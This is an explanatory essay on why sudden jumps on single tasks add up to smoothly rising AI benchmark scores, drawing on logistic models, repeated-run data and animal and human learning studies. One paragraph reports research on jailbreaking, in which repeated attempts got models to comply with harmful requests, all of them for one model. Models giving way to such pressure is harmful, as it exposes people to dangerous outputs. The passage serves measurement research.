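# How sudden jumps on single tasks add up to smooth measures of AI capability

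## Pass rates, averages and the puzzle they pose

Researchers usually measure an AI model by giving it a benchmark, a large set of problems with checkable answers, and reporting the share it gets right. As developers have trained larger models on more data, this share has tended to rise fairly steadily. But on a single problem, several generations of models can fail before one solves it nearly every time. Both patterns can appear in the same models on the same benchmark, which seems odd at first because the overall share is just an average over the single problems.

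### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Three-digit addition is a standard example of a sudden jump. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites results from GPT-3, a family of language models (programs that learn to predict how a text continues) that OpenAI described in 2020. The models differ mainly in size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time.

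Loss, the average error of a model's predictions, shows no such jump. At each point in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the usual measure of its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that followed. That comes to 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Averaged over a large body of text, loss falls so regularly with model size, data or compute (the amount of calculation used in training) that researchers describe the relationship with a fitted formula called a scaling law. Ganguli and colleagues show a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the exponent were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%.

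A developer with such a formula could have forecast the largest model's loss quite well without knowing that the model would be able to add. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that scaling laws mostly predict loss, which correlates with usefulness on average, rather than when a specific skill will appear.

Ganguli and colleagues call the regular part smooth general capability scaling, meaning that loss falls predictably and that lower loss tends to bring better average results across many tasks. They call the irregular part abrupt specific capability scaling and give two examples besides addition. Google's program-writing models solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This is the weakest of their examples, since the larger model still failed most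 of the time. In the other example, Gopher, a model family from DeepMind, scored under 30% on the multiple-choice MMLU exam at sizes below 6 billion parameters, where guessing gives 25%, and 60% at 280 billion. This example fits less well with the contrast between smooth averages and jumpy tasks, because the MMLU score that rose so steeply is itself an average across dozens of subjects.

Ganguli and colleagues explain that the two kinds of scaling can coexist because any specific task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. They compare it to the weather, where single days vary far more than seasonal averages do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one prediction in a million in ordinary text is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%, its loss on those predictions drops from 4.6 to 0.1, but its average loss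 drops by only 0.0000045, which is too little to see on a chart. This explains how a jump can go unnoticed in the average. It does not explain the jump itself, and they wrote that it was not clear when or why such jumps happen.

According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models have gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI had tracked this loss for years but could not predict which abilities would appear at which value.

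### What counts as one task

Here, a task is a single item that a model attempts and is scored on, such as a sum, an exam question or a software assignment. A task's pass rate is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. A model that gets 487 + 765 right in nine attempts out of ten has a pass rate of 90% on that sum. An aggregate score is the average of results over many tasks.

By these definitions, the 80% for three-digit addition is already an aggregate score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a test of 2,000 sums of two random whole numbers from 0 to 999, with credit only for the exact answer. About one in a hundred such sums has both numbers below 100, and some sums need several carries while others need none. These differences affect the model's accuracy. The largest GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, about 25% on four-digit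 sums and about 10% on five-digit ones, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

The steep curve therefore averages over easier and harder items. At 13 billion parameters, a score of 8% could mean that the model always solved 160 of the 2,000 sums and never solved the rest, or that it had about an 8% chance of solving each one. The averages fit both possibilities, so they don't show whether performance on any single sum jumped.

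*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) comes closer to single tasks by reporting how GPT-3-family models of different sizes answered two questions: who was the first president of the United States, and who was the second? The smallest models gave the right names hardly any probability. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, and only still larger models got both right. Yet the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. Whether such jumps come from the model or from all-or-nothing scoring is an old dispute. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* covers it, also using three-digit addition as its example.

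### Thresholds and the logistic curve

Jumps in pass rate are measured against ability, the quantity along which researchers order models from weaker to stronger. Ability can be model size, training compute, training time or a scale fitted to test results. A task's threshold is the ability at which the pass rate reaches 50%. For the GPT-3 family, the question about the second president had a higher threshold than the question about the first. The transition width is the range of ability over which a pass rate, or an aggregate score, goes from low to high, for instance from 10% to 90%.

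The usual way to draw this is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/s))

Here p is the pass rate, a is the model's ability, b is the task's threshold, and s sets how gradual the rise is. The pass rate is 50% when a equals b, 90% when a is 2.2 times s above b, and 10% when a is 2.2 times s below b, so the transition width is about 4.4 times s. The curve is close to a step when s is small, but when s is large the pass rate rises slowly, over many generations of models.

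The addition scores reported by Ganguli and colleagues allow a rough fit of such a curve, though the paper does not include one. If ability is the logarithm of the parameter count, the curve through 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion has its midpoint near 70 billion, and going from 10% to 90% takes a roughly twentyfold increase in size. The curve also gives just under 1% at 2.7 billion parameters, which agrees with what the small models scored. This does not test the curve's shape, because a curve with two free numbers can fit any two points. Still, a twentyfold range is wider than the word "abrupt" suggests, and part of the suddenness comes from the GPT-3 family having no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

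Size was a reasonable stand-in for ability within one family of models in 2020, but it is a bad one for comparing models from different years. Llama 3 8B, which is smaller than the GPT-3 model that scored 8%, solved all the simple additions in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), though that was a different test. The difficulty has moved to longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and most made a noticeable share of errors by 20 digits. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. So a longer sum is not always harder for a given model, and ordering models and tasks along a single line is a simplification, though a useful one.

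Scores also have a ceiling, since nothing can score above 100%. A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish between models, as happened to two-digit addition with the largest GPT-3. A flat stretch at the top of a benchmark is therefore not evidence that models have stopped improving. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, somebody then usually writes a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so the long trend line ends.

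### Two ways to score 50%

A model that scores 50% on a benchmark might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, or it might solve every task half the time. Running each task once cannot distinguish these cases, but repeated runs can. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the probability of passing all k runs of a task as p^k, where p is the probability of passing a single run and the runs are independent. Over five runs, the first model would pass every run on 50% of the tasks, and the second would do so on about 3% (0.5^5).

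Real models come close to both extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business jobs, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and checked whether each run changed the right records and no others. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 differed by one percentage point.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
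|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 runs | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some runs | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks solved in no run | 147 | 31 |

A company that wants to hand over jobs unattended would much prefer Astra. One that can check each result and try again might prefer Kimi-K3, which solved 476 of the tasks at least once against Astra's 360. In terms of thresholds, most of the tasks lie inside Kimi-K3's transition range, and most lie well to one side or the other of Astra's. (Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between runs.)

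The agent tests in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also lean towards all-or-nothing results. Agents passed 19.3% of single runs, and they passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences. If every task had carried the same 19.3% chance, five passes in a row would have occurred about 0.03% of the time. But only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

Whether a model appears to solve a task always or never depends on how many times it was run, and a small number of runs makes thresholds look sharper than they are. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) calculates that a task with a true pass rate of 10% has a 43% chance of staying unsolved through eight runs. If the next model then solves it twice, the task may look as if it jumped from impossible to possible, although the older model could already solve it occasionally.

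### When a gain is qualitative

On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, raising the pass rate on one task from 5% to 95% adds 0.09 percentage points to the aggregate score. For someone who needs that task done, though, a useless tool has become usable. Such a gain can be called "qualitative" even though the average barely changes, because the word describes the user's situation and doesn't imply a break inside the model. The pass rate at which a tool becomes useful doesn't have to be 50%. A programmer who can test the output immediately may accept one success in three, while someone issuing refunds may find 95% too low.

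Programmers described such a change at the end of 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of models that get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they can handle many harder coding problems. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". These are impressions rather than measurements, and they concern coding in general, not a single task. If they are right, many thresholds lay close together, and the average across coding tasks should also have risen steeply.

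We need to know whether pass rates on single tasks really jump, or only seem to because of gaps between models, few runs and strict scoring. We also need to know why aggregate scores often rise smoothly but sometimes do not, as with Gopher on MMLU. Without those answers, we cannot judge whether a steadily rising average justifies any forecast about a particular task, or whether sudden success on one task is a reason to expect success on others.

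## The mathematics of averaging many thresholds

Suppose every task on a benchmark has a sharp threshold, so models below it always fail the task and models above it always pass. A model's score is then the share of tasks whose thresholds lie below its ability. Much of why average scores can rise smoothly while results on single tasks jump depends on this share, and on what changes when the chance of passing a task rises gradually instead of all at once.

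### Counting thresholds

Let F(a) be the share of tasks with thresholds at or below ability a. A model with ability a passes exactly those tasks, so

aggregate score at ability a = F(a)

With many tasks, F is close to a smooth curve whose slope at a is the density of thresholds there, so the average score rises faster where thresholds are closer together. If 3% of the tasks have thresholds between 4.0 and 4.5, the average rises by three percentage points over that range, although the score on each of those tasks goes from 0% to 100%. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) describes a similar effect with difficulty on the horizontal axis. An agent's results on variants of one task form a step, and averaging over many instances gives a more gradual curve.

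The average can look smooth even if the thresholds are unevenly spaced, as long as there are many of them. If 100 thresholds fall at random between 0 and 10, each unit of ability raises the score by an expected 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation is about 1 point. A benchmark with a few dozen tasks can have a bumpy average just because it is small.

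Test writers also influence the density of thresholds. They usually want problems of varied difficulty, which spreads the thresholds out and makes a steady rise more likely. A different selection of problems from the same field could give a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

The counting rule assumes that a more able model never fails a task that a less able one passed. When it does fail such tasks, the average shows only the gains minus the losses. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* tested changes to a small coding agent on 128 tasks, with eight runs of each. The most successful change raised the number of passing runs on 24 tasks, lowered it on 11 and left it unchanged on 93. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but the net gain alone would not have shown that results on any task got worse.

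### Tasks that switch gradually

If each task follows the logistic curve from the previous section, with threshold b and scale s, the chance of passing is exactly the same as if the threshold shifted randomly on every run and the model passed whenever its ability a exceeded the shifted threshold. The shifts would follow a logistic distribution with mean zero and scale s. The aggregate score is therefore still a count of thresholds below a, but each threshold now includes a random shift.

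The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a logistic distribution is π²s²/3. When two independent quantities are added together, their variances add too, which gives

Var(aggregate) = Var(thresholds) + π²s²/3

Var(aggregate) measures the width of the ability range over which the average climbs from 0% to 100%. Its square root, the standard deviation, is a slightly different measure of width from the range between 10% and 90%, but the two grow together. The formula assumes that the random shifts are independent of the thresholds and that s is the same for every task. If s varies, the average of s² replaces s².

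The squares of the two standard deviations add, so the larger one mostly determines the width of the aggregate curve. If the thresholds have a standard deviation ten times that of a single task's curve, the gradualness of the tasks widens the aggregate by only 0.5%, and making every task a perfect step would hardly change the average.

Neither term in the formula can be negative, so the aggregate cannot have a smaller standard deviation than its tasks typically have. A very steep average is therefore evidence that single tasks switch sharply too, but a gradual average is compatible with both sharp and gradual tasks.

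### A hundred tasks

Suppose 100 tasks have thresholds evenly spread from 0 to 10, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, and s is 0.1. A single task's pass rate rises from 10% to 90% over 0.44 units of ability. The average pass rate across all 100 tasks rises from 10% to 90% over about 8 units.

Except near the two ends, each unit of ability adds 10 points to the average, because the model's ability exceeds ten more thresholds. At any given level of ability, only about six tasks have pass rates between 5% and 95%. The model fails nearly all runs of harder tasks and passes nearly all runs of easier ones. As ability rises from 5 to 6, for example, the pass rate on a task with a threshold of 5.5 rises from 0.7% to 99.3%.

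In the width formula, the thresholds contribute 8.33 (for an even spread, the squared range divided by 12) and the tasks contribute 0.03. Even if s were five times as large, the standard deviation of the aggregate would rise only from 2.89 to 3.03.

### When the average jumps too

If the same 100 thresholds are spread over a range of only 0.5, they contribute 0.021 to the variance, less than the 0.033 from the tasks themselves. The average then rises from 10% to 90% over 0.58 units of ability, not much more than the 0.44 for a single task. A one-unit rise in ability, centred on the middle of the range, takes the average from 1.6% to 98.4%. So averaging smooths out the jumps only if they happen at different levels of ability.

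Thresholds can bunch up when tasks depend on the same skill. Suppose the thresholds again lie evenly between 0 and 10, but every task also requires a skill that models only learn at ability 6, such as giving answers in the required format. A task's effective threshold is then its own threshold or 6, whichever is higher. Models below 6 score zero. At 6, about 60 tasks become passable at once, and above that the average rises by 10 points per unit of ability, as it would without the shared requirement. Models may have gradually gained the knowledge needed for those 60 tasks, but it didn't raise their scores until they also had the shared skill.

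In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give an example with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Gopher's average rose steeply. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, replaced the weights in its final layers with random numbers, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0% because they didn't produce answers in a valid format, which every question required. When exam questions made up more than 20%, all the copies scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing.

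Zhao and colleagues think the format explains the sudden rises on MMLU in general. Their experiment only partly supports this, since many copies only rose from zero to chance accuracy, whereas Gopher's steep rise started at about chance and went far beyond it.

Tasks can also share requirements in a less obvious way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes models in which a skill appears once enough separately learned pieces connect into a usable whole. The number of pieces can grow steadily while the connected whole appears within a narrow range. Because these are simplified mathematical models, they show how bunching could happen but not how often it does.

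### What an average cannot reveal

Another 100 tasks could produce nearly the same average without any thresholds of this kind. If the pass rate on each new task is a/10 at ability a (10% at ability 1, 50% at ability 5 and 100% at ability 10), the average is also a/10. This is never more than 0.7 percentage points from the original average, and the gap is that large only at the very ends of the ability range. Yet as ability rises from 5 to 6, about ten of the original tasks go from failing to passing, while the pass rate on every new task rises by ten percentage points.

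At ability 5 the two sets would give these results:

| | Separate thresholds, s = 0.1 | Same pass rate on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks with pass rates between 5% and 95% | 6 | 100 |
| Tasks passed in all of 5 runs | about 48 | about 3 |
| Tasks with mixed results in 20 runs | about 7 | 100 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 4 runs | about 52 | about 94 |

Researchers could not tell these sets apart by measuring the average score more precisely, or by testing more models and keeping only the averages.

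An average also cannot show whether the nature of progress has changed. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common impression that recent models have improved especially on hard tasks. In data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the gains do shift over time towards tasks that take people longer. But a single logistic model with steadily rising ability reproduces most of this shift. Models already pass nearly all the easy tasks, so further gains can only come from tasks whose thresholds they have not yet reached.

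Meng and colleagues then tested whether models did better on hard problems than their results on easier ones predicted. They used results for 66 models on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard, and estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Models released since September 2024 did better on the hard problems than predicted, by an amount that would raise a pass rate of 18% to about 25%. The effect is modest and applies to one kind of programming, and they could find it only because they had the results for each problem.

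### Using repeated runs to tell the cases apart

Repeated runs of each task supply the missing information, as they do for the two ways to score 50%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a model's results into data variance, which comes from some questions having higher pass rates than others, and prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. For results scored 0 or 1 with an average of 50%, the total is always 0.25. All of it is prediction variance if every task has a pass rate of 50%, but only 4% of it is in the example with separate thresholds.

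There is also a way to work out s from such data. On a logistic curve with pass rate p, the slope is p(1 − p)/s, and the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is the prediction variance. So if all tasks share the same s,

s = prediction variance / slope of the aggregate score

In the example, this is 0.01 divided by 0.1, which gives the correct value, 0.1. The set where all tasks have the same pass rate would give 2.5, so each task would take about 11 units of ability to go from a 10% to a 90% pass rate. This is only a rough equivalent, because that set's curves are straight lines rather than logistic. The method needs repeated runs of one model, plus other models close enough in ability to estimate the slope.

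Real agents fall between the extremes. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 250 programs with security flaws to find and repair, without telling them what the flaws were. Each agent made four attempts at each program.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 64.2% | 67.1% | 57.6% |
| Passed in all 4 attempts | 138 | 132 | 92 |
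| Mixed results | 44 | 66 | 92 |
| Passed in no attempt | 68 | 52 | 66 |
| Share passed at least once | 72.8% | 79.2% | 73.6% |

If GPT-6 Astra had the same 64.2% chance of repairing each program, it would have repaired 98% of them at least once. It repaired 73%, so its chances must vary widely from one program to another. DeepSeek's model has a lower average but gained almost twice as much from retries and ended up slightly ahead. More of its pass rates on these programs lie in the middle.

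*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gives similar results for aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Twelve models tried each of 73 tasks three times, and 31% of the model-task pairs had both successes and failures. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash each passed 59% of runs, but qwen3.7-max passed all three runs on 51% of tasks and gemini-3.5-flash on 43%. If success on each task were a perfect step, so that a model always passed or always failed it, both models would have passed all three runs on 59% of tasks. If each model had the same chance of passing every task, the figure would have been 21%.

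Wang's comparisons between pairs of models point more towards gradual differences. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error due to rerunning the models. So when one model gets a question right that another gets wrong, the cause is often luck in a single run rather than the question lying between the two models' thresholds. A newly solved task may therefore not reflect a new ability.

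Even many repeated runs of one model are not quite enough to show that tasks have sharp thresholds. A benchmark could contain 50 trivial tasks and 50 that are impossible, for example because their scoring is faulty. Its pass rates would look like the result of sharp thresholds, but no task would ever switch from fail to pass as models improved. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the original agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs. Modified agents then ran those tasks another 664 times in total and passed 10 times, on 7 tasks. These runs cannot show whether the other 76 tasks are impossible or have thresholds far above these agents' ability. To observe a threshold, researchers have to run the same task repeatedly on a series of models and find some models that fail it and some that pass.

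Models also may not all fit on a single scale of ability. If they did, and luck played no part, the more able of two models would pass every task the other passed. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 programs that GPT-6 Astra never did, but GPT-6 Astra repaired 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of this is chance, since there were only four attempts. But the leading agent also varied with the programming language and the type of flaw, so a task's threshold probably depends somewhat on which model's ability is rising.

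### Gaps between models and between training runs

When models are far apart in ability, a steep but continuous curve can look like a jump, as partly happened with GPT-3's addition scores. In the example with separate thresholds, a task's pass rate rises from 10% to 90% over 0.44 units of ability. If successive models are 0.1 units apart, four or five of them land in that range and the climb is visible. If they are one unit apart, 56% of tasks go from below 10% to above 90% from one model to the next. At two units apart, 78% do.

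In such cases the data put an upper limit on the transition width, since the whole climb must fit between two neighbouring models. They put no lower limit on it, because a true discontinuity and a climb over half the gap would produce the same two points. Zhao therefore treats the transition width as the quantity to estimate. The curve may be smooth for every finite model and still approach a step as some measure of scale grows, so the width of the transition matters more than whether the curve is continuous.

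Differences between training runs add to the problem. Developers usually train one model of each size, and the result depends partly on the random starting values of the parameters and the random order of the training data. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by training small models hundreds of times at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, with few in between.

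As the models got larger, the share of runs in the high-accuracy group grew gradually, and the average accuracy over all runs rose fairly smoothly. With only one run per size, the skill would have seemed to appear suddenly if the run at one size came from the low-accuracy group and the run at the next size came from the high-accuracy group. With other random starting values, the same sizes gave nearly straight lines. The jump was real in the sense that each model either could or couldn't do the longer sums, but the size at which it happened depended partly on chance.

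Successful runs did appear abruptly in this experiment, once the models had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that relate different positions in a text to each other) per layer. Models below this minimum seem to have been unable to do the task. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so an estimate of it from a single series of models would have been too high.

### How repeated attempts produce a power law

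Averaging widened the curves in the examples so far, but it can also change a curve's type. The clearest case is when a model tries the same problem many times.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 10%, each attempt multiplies the chance of failing every attempt by 0.9, leaving 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

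If a model's chances p of solving many problems on a single attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its chance of failing a problem k times in a row, (1 − p)^k, averages exactly 1/(k + 1). So 10% of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. For large k this is a power law, in which ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. The chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially, but the average falls more slowly because the remaining problems tend to be harder. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k, and most of those left have p below 1/k.

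The general result depends on how common very small chances are. Suppose that near zero the density of p is C·p^(β − 1), where C and β are positive constants. For β = 1 the density is flat, as in the even case, and for β below 1 the problems pile up near zero. The average share of failures after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k times this density. When k is large, only small values of p contribute, and there (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses a short substitution, z = pk, to get from there to the answer:

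average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) · C·p^(β − 1) dp = C·k^(−β) ∫ e^(−z) · z^(β − 1) dz = C·Γ(β)·k^(−β)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(β), which doesn't depend on k, so the average failure falls as k to the power −β. The exponent depends only on the density of very hard problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove this result and its converse: if the average follows a power law, then under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form. The power law can fail in several ways. If every problem has at least some minimum chance of being solved, the average eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the average also falls faster than any power of k if tiny chances exist but are rare enough. If the model has no chance on some problems, the average levels off above zero. A real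 benchmark has a finite number of problems, so even a good power law can hold only over a limited range.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on two existing sets of results. In one, Pythia language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers had tried up to 10,000 times to get models to comply with each of 159 harmful requests, a practice known as jailbreaking. In both sets, the failure rate on single problems fell exponentially with more attempts. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the average failure rate once failures are rare, followed a power law for all but one of the models.

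The fitted exponents for the Pythia models rise with size, from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. According to the fitted curve, the largest model solves 47% of problems within 100 attempts and 87% within 10,000. For text jailbreaks, the exponents range from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini. All of these exponents are below 1, so in each case the problems' success rates per attempt cluster near zero.

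The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, whose average fell faster than a power law. Every harmful request worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the decline. The theory predicts this, so the exception is good evidence for it.

Two details weaken the test somewhat. The jailbreaking attempts stopped after the first success and came in batches of 60, so they were not strictly independent samples. The theorem is about large k, when few failures remain, but according to the fitted curve, the smallest Pythia model still fails about three quarters of the problems after 10,000 attempts. A straight line in that range is consistent with the explanation but does not follow from the theorem alone.

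Schaeffer and colleagues use this result to predict the curve by estimating the distribution of p, rather than by extending a line through the averages. With n attempts per problem they can't measure chances much below 1/n, but they can count how many problems fall below that limit and fit a distribution that matches the count. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line. They don't know why benchmarks should have this kind of distribution, but they suggest that designers may choose problems with a spread of difficulty and that researchers may pay more attention to results that follow a neat law.

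If a task's threshold b is several times s above a model's ability a, the logistic curve gives a pass rate of about e^(−(b − a)/s). Making k attempts multiplies this small chance by about k, which has the same effect as raising the model's ability by s·ln k. In the example with s = 0.1, ten attempts equal a gain of 0.23 units of ability, or about two more tasks out of 100. With s = 1, they would equal a gain of 2.3 units. Large gains from retries therefore indicate that tasks switch gradually.

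Evenly spread thresholds would not produce a power law, since each tenfold increase in attempts would then solve the same number of additional tasks until none were left. For a power law, the thresholds have to thin out exponentially above the model's ability. If the share of tasks more than d units above it falls as e^(−λd), the exponent β equals λ times s. A small exponent can therefore mean that tasks switch sharply, or that many thresholds still lie far ahead, and the curve of average success against attempts fits both. (Power laws also appear in training loss, where one explanation is that models learn common skills before rare ones. When averages follow an S-shaped curve instead, *EdgeBench* (2026) derives it from tasks with similar midpoints and speeds.)

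## Learning experiments on animals and people

Psychologists faced the averaging problem long before language models existed, but they averaged over learners instead of tasks. They would train, say, twenty rats to expect food after a signal and plot the group's mean response on each trial. The resulting learning curves were usually smooth, and many theorists assumed that each animal also learned smoothly.

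### What a group curve can and cannot show

The psychologist Krechevsky argued in the 1930s that only the study of individual animals gives real information about their behaviour, according to the review *Slow or sudden* (2022). William Estes showed in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) that any group curve could have come from an unlimited variety of individual curves, so the shape of the individual curves can't be inferred from the shape of the group curve.

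Suppose one learner jumps from 0% to 100% at trial 10 and another at trial 30. Between those trials their average score is 50%, which neither learner ever scores. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, describe such an average as a picture of what no participant was doing. A learner halfway between these two would jump at trial 20, so the average isn't a typical learner's curve either. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, explains that averaging a function's results generally gives a different answer from applying the function to averaged inputs.

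Estes still saw a use for group curves. A precise hypothesis about individuals implies a particular group curve, so group data can refute the hypothesis even though they cannot prove it. Averaging also preserves a few curve shapes. For example, the mean of several straight lines is a straight line.

### Abrupt changes in individual animals

Almost fifty years later, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The Learning Curve*, examined individual records from standard experiments in which pigeons learned to peck a lit key that signalled food, and rabbits and rats learned to blink at a warning signal. They also examined records of rats approaching a food hopper, rats in a plus-shaped maze, and mice searching for a platform in a pool of water.

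An animal's responses vary a lot from trial to trial, which makes a change hard to see. Gallistel and his co-authors therefore plotted the running total of responses. The slope of this line is the response rate, so a change in rate appears as a bend. Their program found the point where the record was furthest from a straight line, then tested whether the rates before and after it differed by more than expected by chance. They also fitted each record with a Weibull function, a curve that can range from a slow climb to a near-vertical step.

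Individual animals went abruptly from their untrained to their trained level of responding, often almost in a single step. The rise was at least as steep as the curves that describe how people go from missing a faint signal to detecting it. The group curves were gradual mainly because the animals started responding at different times.

Gallistel and his co-authors concluded that a group curve cannot give an individual's rate of learning. The same curve can arise whether individuals learn suddenly or gradually. Suppose that on every trial, each animal that is not yet responding has a 5% chance of switching to full responding. On average, 40% of the animals will have switched after 10 trials, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. If instead every animal learns gradually, closing 5% of the remaining gap to full responding on each trial, the average response reaches the same percentages of the maximum.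 Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, points out this equivalence, which matters because the gradual rule is the basis of many standard theories of learning. The 5% is each animal's speed of learning under the gradual rule, but under the sudden rule it only reflects how long animals tend to wait before they switch. Gallistel and his co-authors recommended measuring each animal's delay before it starts to respond.

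One proposal is that an animal might start responding suddenly once its evidence that food is coming passes a decision threshold. But the learning itself could still be gradual, with an association strengthening slowly over many trials while the animal's behaviour shows only a tiny part of that growth.

### Gradual rises and false steps

Other researchers have found slower changes in individual animals. Harris says a 2008 study by Kehoe and colleagues reported that rabbits' conditioned eye responses grew continuously during training. Harris gave 23 rats a 30-second sound or light followed by a food pellet, 20 times a day for 18 days. He counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before the signal. One rat almost stopped responding partway through, so he left it out.

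He fitted the same kind of flexible curve to each remaining rat. On average, responding took 129 trials, or more than six days of training, to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. A different way of subtracting the baseline reduced this to 97 trials. Individual rats ranged from 7 to 357 trials in the main analysis, so a few did change quickly. The curves explained only about 30% of the variation in a typical rat's responses, so the exact number of trials for any one rat is somewhat uncertain. Still, a typical rise lasting around a hundred trials is hard to reconcile with a general rule that animals learn in one step.

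Harris then tried a method that Morris and Bouton had used in 2006. He found the sharpest rise in each rat's record, lined up the records on that trial and averaged them. The average jumped from one trial to the next, which seemed to contradict his own curves. So he generated artificial records from smooth learning curves with random noise added, and the same method produced almost the same jump.

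The program tends to pick places where a low count happens to come just before a high one. Lining up the records at those places makes these chance jumps look like a common pattern. Harris's simulation shows that this kind of jump can't settle whether the rats learned suddenly or smoothly, though it doesn't show that they learned smoothly.

### Steps in human practice

Separating real steps from noise takes long records, preferably from many learners. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analyzed 25,280 records from 22,460 users of the brain-training website Lumosity. Each record contained a person's first 500 scores on one of four exercises, such as judging whether a symbol matched the previous one or making words from three given letters.

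Psychologists have long described improvement with practice by a power law:

score after t exercises = u − a(t + d)^(−c)

Here u is the level the learner approaches, a sets the size of the improvement, d shifts the starting point and c determines how quickly the gains shrink. A single curve of this kind explained more than 99% of the variation in the average scores on all four exercises. Individual learners need not follow a power law for their average to do so. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) proves that averaging exponential curves can produce a power law, much as averaging does for repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty.

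Donner and Hardy fitted each person's scores with up to ten power-law pieces, each at least 50 exercises long. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky writes in *Power Steps to Perfection*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study, that one smooth curve best described the scores of only 14% to 22% of people, depending on the exercise. Most people's scores had two or three pieces. When there was more than one, the first typically lasted about 125 exercises, or two to three months.

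Scores fell at first after 78% of the breaks, but after more than 80% of them the new curve overtook the old one within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy think people were switching to strategies that worked better in the long run. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and had no record of the strategies people used.

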